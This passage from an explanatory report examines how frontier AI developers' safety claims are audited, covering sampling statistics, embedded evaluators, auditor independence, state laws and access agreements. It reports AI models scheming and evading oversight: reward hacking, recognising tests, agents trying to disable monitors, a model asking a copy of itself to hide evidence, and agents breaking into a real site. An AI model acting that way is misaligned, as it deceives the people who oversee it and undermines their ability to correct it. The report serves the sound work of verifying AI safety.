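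These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Three attempts at each of 20 exercises make 60 attempts, but if a model that fails an exercise once always fails it, the auditor learns no more from them than from 20. The developer also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a developer who can run three batches of 59 attempts and publish one with no successes has a 14% chance of getting such a batch.

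A claim should also state whether a success rate is per attempt or over several attempts, because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds in just under 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to exercises and effort like those in the test. Fifty-nine failures against web servers do not establish a limit on what the model can do against a phone network. Similarly, no number of runs in the original harness would have shown that changing two settings could triple Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

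### Splitting a broad claim into parts

Nobody can draw a random sample of exercises to test a claim like "this model will not work against its developers". A safety case divides such a claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer might argue that its system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo Research, where several of them worked, has since narrowed the question to subversion, a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues.

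*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an agreement, announced in November 2026, for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI examining versions of four claims. In OpenAI's wording, quoted by thezvi, the claims are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

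For the claim about training, the auditor needs to see what the developer rewarded. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) lists intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training, the practice environments, the reward signals, the datasets and how the developer responded to warning signs. An auditor could search these for cases where a model received more reward for disabling a check than for passing it. Finding none would support the claim but not prove it, because a harmful incentive may not be found in any single task. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as this kind of training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

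To test whether subversion can be elicited from a model, evaluators give it opportunities and watch what it does, but the model may realise it is being watched. OpenAI found that models' reasoning about their tests sometimes became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can also recognise the test and wrongly guess that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions, so bad results can be misleading as well as good ones.

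The claim about internal use depends on logs and on the share of subversion attempts that the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors flag nothing in 60,000 sessions. If they catch every attempt, the auditor can be 95% confident that models attempt subversion in fewer than about one session in 20,000. If they catch one attempt in ten, the limit rises to one in 2,000, and if they catch none, the auditor can't set a limit. Apollo's October version of the claim was that subversion was "never attempted", which a sample of sessions cannot show.

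Detection is therefore the hardest part to show, and the claim about internal use fails without it. The auditor has to establish how the monitors would have responded to attempts that nobody knows about. The auditor can plant attempts and count how many the monitors catch. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. But simulations don't test how the monitors would respond to methods the testers haven't thought of.

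A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer would detect serious misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. In some of the reported incidents, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal. Training records that confirm this would be some of the best evidence for the detection claim.

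In October, Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". The November versions use "detectable", which is a weaker claim because reasoning can be detectable even if no monitor in use detects it. The change may be only shorthand, but the final conclusion should name the monitor and give the share of attempts it catches. It should also list what Apollo examined, since OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

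### True of the part, misleading about the company

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even from a claim that is precise and true. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. For example, the public model may fail nearly every intrusion exercise while an internal research model with wider permissions completes many of them. The break-in at Hugging Face came from agents inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

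In *configuration drift*, the auditor examines the right system, but the developer later changes it. A new tool or a looser filter can make the intrusion claim false even if the model stays the same. The claim should therefore list the changes that would invalidate it. METR's review of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similarly judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors "with no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". A reader can check whether the same is true of the next version.

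The safety of a system also may not follow from the safety of its parts, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety and security*. A model that refuses to break into a network when asked in a chat might still do so inside software that splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

*Boundary mismatch* is a gap between the security of a product and the security of the model and systems behind it. If thieves can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can run it without the safeguards. The claim that the public version refuses to attack networks would still be true but would matter little.

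A certificate can make a narrow claim about one model and list the company's other systems that it does not cover, so that readers at least see what is missing. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. They are right about the danger of judging one system alone, but "this company manages its risks well" is much harder to prove false than "this model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts".

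### What developers are asked to report

No single standard yet requires developers to publish all of this. Under STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025, developers would report what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions. STREAM began with chemical and biological tests, so it applies less directly to the intrusion claim. Anthropic's November 2026 advice is broader. As Ryan summarises it, developers should report statistical uncertainty, document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, and check AI graders against human experts.

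Both are voluntary, and developers fell well short of them when Brundage and colleagues surveyed their practices in December 2025. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

Good records also matter after publication, because testers sometimes discover that a test was faulty. The evaluation company Irregular ran an exercise for OpenAI in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. The fictional target's name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked the real site. The SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers of such tests should be able to find out months later whether a fault affected their own runs. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs this summer and found three in which its models had reached real systems. An evaluator that records the model version, harness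 settings and environment for each run can do that kind of search and identify which published scores need correcting.

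## Choosing, paying and licensing the auditor

Good records let an auditor find its own mistakes months later, but the auditor also needs a reason to look for them and the freedom to report what it finds. It may have neither if it relies on the developer for its next contract. Its independence depends mostly on who selects it, who pays it, who checks its work and who can remove it.

### Who selects the auditor

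At present, the developer usually chooses the auditor. In an invented example, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects five more years of work if it passes the intrusion claim, but no more work if it doesn't. If the claim is false, an honest report costs the auditor $10 million. If outsiders discover one in ten false passes, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $100 million for honesty to be more profitable. By comparison, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

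If someone else picks the next auditor, and the choice doesn't depend on what the current auditor reports, the $10 million drops out of the calculation and a much smaller penalty is enough.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job of hiring and overseeing a listed company's auditor to a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor examines. The White House Accord of September 2026 also gives a board committee a role, which *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes as overseeing the auditor's findings and the company's response. But directors owe their duties to the company, and a false pass can help the company while hurting a bank that relies on the result.

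A public overseer could instead choose the auditor at random. But a firm good at testing a model's knowledge of biology may be poor at testing its ability to break into networks, so the overseer would have to choose from the firms qualified to audit the particular claim. For some claims, there might be only two or three.

### Ratings that issuers paid for

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, which let Jiang, Stanford and Xie compare the two arrangements in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose,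 but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in larger fees.

The same arrangement did much more damage in the mortgage boom. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl recounts that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. This is the auditor-shopping calculation described earlier. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006.

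The rating agencies failed partly because of how they were paid and partly because they used poor models of what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same modeling mistake, but the conflict gave these agencies little reason to look for it. They had government recognition throughout, and it did not prevent the failure.

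In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board, rather than the issuer of a security, would choose the credit rating agency. The commission never introduced such a system.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what such a change can do comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants with a high potential to pollute already had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor that they chose and paid.

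The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into a control group, which carried on as before, and a treatment group of 233. Treatment plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to them at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

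In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors falsified them. About 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut that share by around 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more honestly at the treatment plants, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring better auditors.

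Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. This modest average reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It also doesn't show that a ban on result-dependent fees would be enough, although that is the part American AI laws have adopted.

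How far the result transfers to AI depends on the claim. The conflict of interest is the same, but Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke, and a second technician could test the same chimney a few weeks later. The intrusion claim can be rechecked almost as well if the parties write it out in full, because another team can rerun the 181 exercises on the same version of the model. For a claim that a model does not try to subvert its developers, there is no agreed measurement to compare with the auditor's.

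Another difference is that Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while only six companies signed the Accord. Repeating a sample of the measurements in Gujarat revealed a lot about the auditors because there were so many plants. If each Accord company commissioned one audit a year, an overseer that repeated one audit in five would repeat about one a year, and most auditors would rightly expect their work not to be checked. The overseer would do better to repeat a random fifth of the steps in every audit.

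Gujarat's plants also could not leave the scheme. AI developers have some good reasons to refuse a stranger access to their most valuable files, and they can leave a voluntary scheme to avoid granting it. Random assignment therefore probably needs to be required by law and to draw from a list of auditors whose security developers have had a chance to examine.

### Where the money could come from

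Developers are the easiest source of money for audits, and the supply of auditors can grow as fast as developers are willing to pay. It also seems fair for the company that profits from the model to bear the cost. Illinois and California both allow developers to pay their auditors, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. That condition prevents a developer from paying for a pass, but the auditor may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract.

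With a central pool, developers pay into a fund and the overseer selects and pays the auditor, so no developer chooses or directly pays its own auditor. This arrangement is the closest to the one that worked in Gujarat. But the overseer must set the fee without a market price to guide it, and auditors will skimp if the fee is too low. Developers also need somewhere to complain, because they cannot dismiss an auditor for being slow or careless.

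A levy goes further and charges every large developer, including those not audited that year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its income from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will charge large developers shares of the state's cost of administering the law, but this levy does not pay the auditors. A levy provides steady income and lets an overseer examine companies that would never volunteer. With only a few companies paying, though, one that disputed its share in court could leave the overseer short of money.

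An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a fault, so it has an interest in accuracy. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance for AI agents with a certification standard, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer that certification together with a conventional examination of a company's controls, and that the technical tests are repeated every quarter. But an insurer wants the findings for its own pricing and has little reason to publish them. It also has no financial interest in preventing harm beyond the policy's limit, and the worst harms exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all, and that their requests to exclude it were still awaiting government decisions in January 2026.

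Donors fund some of the best-known evaluators. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It therefore can't lose a fee by reporting bad news, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and the developer can withdraw that permission as easily as it could withdraw a fee. Donors can also have their own interests. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the backers of AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, included AIUC and Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed private verifiers.

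Governments can fund evaluations from taxes and, unlike everyone else on this list, can compel a company to cooperate. They can also hold classified information about weapons. But a government may want its own country's developers to win, and ministers can cut an evaluator's budget after an unwelcome report. Scholl doubts that any arrangement can keep facts apart from politics, and points out that being safe has not protected vaccines from politics.

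The evidence favours funding compulsory audits through a pool or a levy, with an overseer assigning the work. Donor money is better suited to developing new tests, which nobody has yet ordered, and insurance is better suited to covering ordinary commercial losses.

### Who checks the auditor and who can remove it

The accounting overseer's inspectors reopen the files of finished audits and look for work the auditor skipped. Illinois has no equivalent for AI audits. The state's attorney general will receive a redacted copy of each AI audit report and can sue a developer that fails to have an independent audit. But the Act sets no penalties for an auditor that does the job badly.

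California will rely on complaints, and anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state. The bank in the example could make little use of this because it never sees the auditor's files. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to know of a skipped step, so it matters that the law forbids auditors from silencing them or punishing them for reporting it.

A developer that can dismiss its auditor can dismiss one for being critical. When an American listed company changes auditors, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois has no such rule for AI. A reader could see that the auditor had changed by comparing two annual reports, but would not learn why.

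An overseer also has to be able to remove a bad auditor, but the threat of removal is weaker when there are few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. If only three firms are qualified, threatening to suspend an individual auditor or bar a firm from one type of audit is more believable than threatening to close a firm.

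Auditors can lose their independence without any money changing hands. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that such auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and almost become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the individual auditors would keep that access and limit the friendships, but newcomers would repeatedly need training.

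The prospect of a job with the developer creates a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. California considered one such waiting period but enacted a weaker rule, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

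### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed in 2023 that AI developers be required to use licensed verifiers. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and each developer would choose which licensed firm to hire. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, supports a similar system of "independent verification organisations". In his version, participation is voluntary, and developers that join gain partial protection from lawsuits.

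Supporters hope that competing verifiers would keep finding better ways to measure safety, faster than a ministry could write rules. A verifier whose clients missed the government's targets would lose its licence. Freedman also argues that the system would separate factual questions about AI from political choices.

Scholl replies that the verifiers would compete for developers, who want speed and low cost, so each verifier would do the least that the government allowed. The developers' customers might not object, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspector, but a company that buys an AI system may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features. He also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would solve the problem, because the rating agencies' penalties came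 years after the profits and never threatened their survival.

Hadfield and Clark offer a partial answer. In their version, as Scholl acknowledges, the private regulator can impose meaningful penalties on a client without cutting off its own income. Because every developer must have a regulator, clients can't leave a strict one and go without, though they can still switch to a more lenient one.

Random assignment would prevent that, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. An overseer could preserve competition by giving more assignments to verifiers that caught more errors, so that they competed to find faults instead of to please developers. The overseer would need a good way to measure how many faults each verifier misses, which is hard but may be feasible. Scholl concludes that a market of this kind will never be sensible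 if safety is the main goal. He is right about a market in which developers choose their verifiers, but Gujarat's auditors were private firms too, and they became much more honest when the rules changed.

Another reason to involve private auditors, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that relying entirely on governments would require them to have enough expertise, staff and speed.

California has already had a version of this dispute. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let the attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption before the bill passed, which took away developers'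 main incentive to join but also means that a lax certifier cannot protect a careless developer in court.

### The rules as enacted

| Rule | What it requires | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted report | From 1 January 2028 | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
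| California SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for designating verifiers; no developer has to use one | By 1 January 2028 | The Government Operations Agency, through procedures to suspend or end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register before offering audits needed for compliance with state law | From 1 January 2029 | The same agency, which can remove an auditor and refer it to the attorney general |
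| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies whether to create a framework for verifiers | Report due 1 November 2026 | Nobody; companies have no duties under it |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories have outside evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |

Of the American laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going significantly further than the laws of California and New York. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with specialists in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor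 nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act creates no licence or list of approved auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess internal controls, and disclose the method and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and the redacted report. The duties to follow a published safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first audits may cover rules that a developer has just started to apply. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is the greater threat. A federal law with equivalent audits could eventually replace the state's requirements if Illinois formally accepted it.

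California has done more to regulate auditors than to create work for them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a designated verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The verifier must not depend on that company for its operations or management. The state can end a designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses, among other things. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under the state's standards will be relevant but not conclusive.

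AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. They may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must disclose anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. These disclosures would help a relying party a great deal, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company.

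The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as creating a licensing process. The coalition's staff testified for both bills, and the description is generous because the agency does not have to assess whether an auditor is competent. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the standards it uses, a description of up to 500 words and similar information. Registration also covers only audits required to comply with state law, and California's law on frontier developers does not require an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for mandates in California and New York but that both were dropped.

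Virginia has only ordered a study. In the *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asks the commission to consider the available measures of risk, the cost to the state and, if the commission favours a framework for independent verification, whether to license verifiers. The Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for the study.

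The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risks, signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a far more serious threat than the one in Illinois, although the Code doesn't license evaluators either.

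The White House Accord is even less specific. Its signatories agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess them. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls to check a few of them, another could open everything to a team with no other ties to the company, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but she is right about what the Accord omits.

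### What an auditor's credentials test

In the absence of a licence, a relying party may look for credentials. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for organisations that certify products, processes and services. It covers their competence, their procedures and their impartiality, and it separates the people who examine a product from those who decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. (Certificates for companies and for products support quite different conclusions, which a later section explains.)

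An accreditor that applies these standards checks whether the auditor has suitable staff, keeps proper records and manages its conflicts of interest. An auditor could meet every requirement and still fail to notice that a developer had supplied a weaker model for the intrusion exercises.

In 2025 ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, introduced a professional certificate in AI auditing for individuals who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as AI governance, operations and audit techniques. Those who pass should know what evidence to request, but the exam does not test whether they can break through a model's safeguards. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, from assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, and says neither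 background qualifies a person to assess everything. California, however, treats a licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards as satisfying AB 1405's rules on independence and competence.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme designed for this work, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could update its methods as quickly as the private sector does.

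An overseer could test auditors directly. Laboratories that measure lead in water are already tested with samples whose lead content the organiser knows. The overseer could likewise give an auditor claims and supporting files, some with planted faults, such as a swapped model or a missing batch of failed attempts.

Even a small test of this kind would be informative. The strict auditor in the earlier example passes 10% of false claims and the lenient one 40%. If the overseer hid ten false claims among true ones and accredited only auditors that passed at most one of the false ones, the strict auditor would succeed about 74% of the time and the lenient one about 5%. The true claims are needed because otherwise an auditor could qualify by failing everything. The test would measure skill better than honesty, since the auditor would have no client to please. It would therefore have to be combined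 with repeat checks on real audits.

### How many auditors there are

Developers in Illinois will soon need auditors, and there aren't many. MultiState calculates that the state's 2028 deadline leaves about a year and a half from the law's adoption to build the expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A year earlier, the state had passed a law that trusts developers to manage their risks and relies on government bodies to verify their claims.

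Most evaluators are small. According to Fortune, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, out of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, but it also does research and advises the government. By comparison, the US body that oversees accounting firms had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, even though the firms do the audits.

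AVERI's target is about $460,000 per employee per year, which gives a rough idea of what an audit might cost. At that rate, Apollo Research's placement of six people at OpenAI for four months would cost about $0.9 million, and a team of 20 working for a full year would cost about $9 million, excluding the cost of computing power. The larger sum is nearly 2% of revenue for a developer just large enough for the Illinois law to cover, but 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest developers. Desai worries more that an expensive process could shut out smaller ones.

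Audit teams are hard to staff. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because auditors cannot examine work that none of them understands. On that view, even a team of 20 may be too small to audit a company that collects its own data, trains its own models and runs them on its own computers.

The shortage also makes strict independence rules harder to apply, because many qualified people gained their experience at a developer. California's 12-month rule is a sensible compromise. An engineer who has just left OpenAI's safety team cannot audit the work she was responsible for there, but she can audit Anthropic's models straight away.

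## Settling what the auditor may see and publish

Even a skilled, independent auditor needs a contract, which determines what systems, files and people it can access and how much of its findings it can share. A developer can give an auditor full access but forbid it to publish anything. The audit may then help the developer fix its mistakes, but the bank in the example learns nothing from it.

### What each level of access can support

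Specialists sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as any customer can. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees part of what happens in between, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the reasoning it wrote before answering. White-box access lets the auditor read and change the weights, and so trace the model's internal calculations and train it further.

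*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model, closer study of how it works, and extra training that can bring out hidden abilities. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that outside evaluators often still get limited access, limited information and little time. It adds that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

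The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. One success through black-box access is enough to show that a model can complete an intrusion exercise. Failures alone do not show that the model is incapable of it, so for that claim the auditor needs a version without refusals and a way to train that version on similar exercises. The developer can provide this without handing over the weights by running the auditor's training job on its own computers and letting the auditor query the result.

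Black-box access suits safeguard claims better, because most attackers have nothing more. But an attacker can spend months trying to get past the filters, while an auditor may have only days. Giving the auditor a description of how the filters work helps make up for the shorter time.

A model's outputs alone are weak evidence for claims about its tendencies. A model may leave its monitoring software running because it has no tendency to interfere, or because it has recognised a test, and its written reasoning can help an auditor tell which. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. White-box methods, which examine a model's internal calculations, might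 also reveal what the model doesn't write down, but researchers cannot yet use them to read a model's aims reliably.

An auditor can often check a process claim without access to the model. To confirm that the developer ran the intrusion exercises on the final version before release, the auditor needs dated records and someone who can explain them. This is one reason the 2026 agreements cover laptops, office space and interviews as well as models.

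### The agreements of 2026

Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the companies' negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

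The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second idea would be expensive because so few evaluators are qualified, but the fear is reasonable. METR disclosed in an August entry of its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

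Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October, which CNA describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. The table compares their terms.

| Agreement | Access | Staff and duration | Can the developer veto publication? | What it can redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
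| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report | – | Yes, it must approve | Whatever it declines to approve | – |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | – | No | Some information | Yes, and challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people | No, for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and challenge them publicly |
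| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, data and training records; approved employees | Six people, four months | No general veto, but it must confirm some employee statements | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI, METR | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | – | OpenAI says it seeks no approval over full reports | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under the same practice |
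| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations of trained models | – | As for METR | As for METR | As for METR |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal calculations of models during training | – | As for METR | As for METR | As for METR |

METR has the most freedom at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An evaluator with that freedom can find a problem that nobody thought to include in the contract.

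Apollo is much more confined. Besides the limits of the scope they agreed, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Withholding is more serious than redacting, because Apollo has seen the redacted material and can take it into account, but neither Apollo nor its readers can weigh a file that OpenAI never handed over.

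Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the November terms fell well short of that. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

METR's work at OpenAI is also limited to one training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. That freedom matters more than the number of files METR sees, because a developer that chooses every question can avoid an awkward answer without hiding anything.

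Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. thezvi compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a bank should not treat its findings as an audit.

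Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. It could therefore have blocked any published report from the lowest tier. Because SecureBio's review was announced publicly, however, readers will notice if no report appears.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI had worse publication terms than any of these. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report in 2026 but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed.

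### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is the fullest example of what an outside evaluator can learn and then not publish. Anthropic started the process earlier in the year, separately from the three tiers. METR worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published on 5 November.

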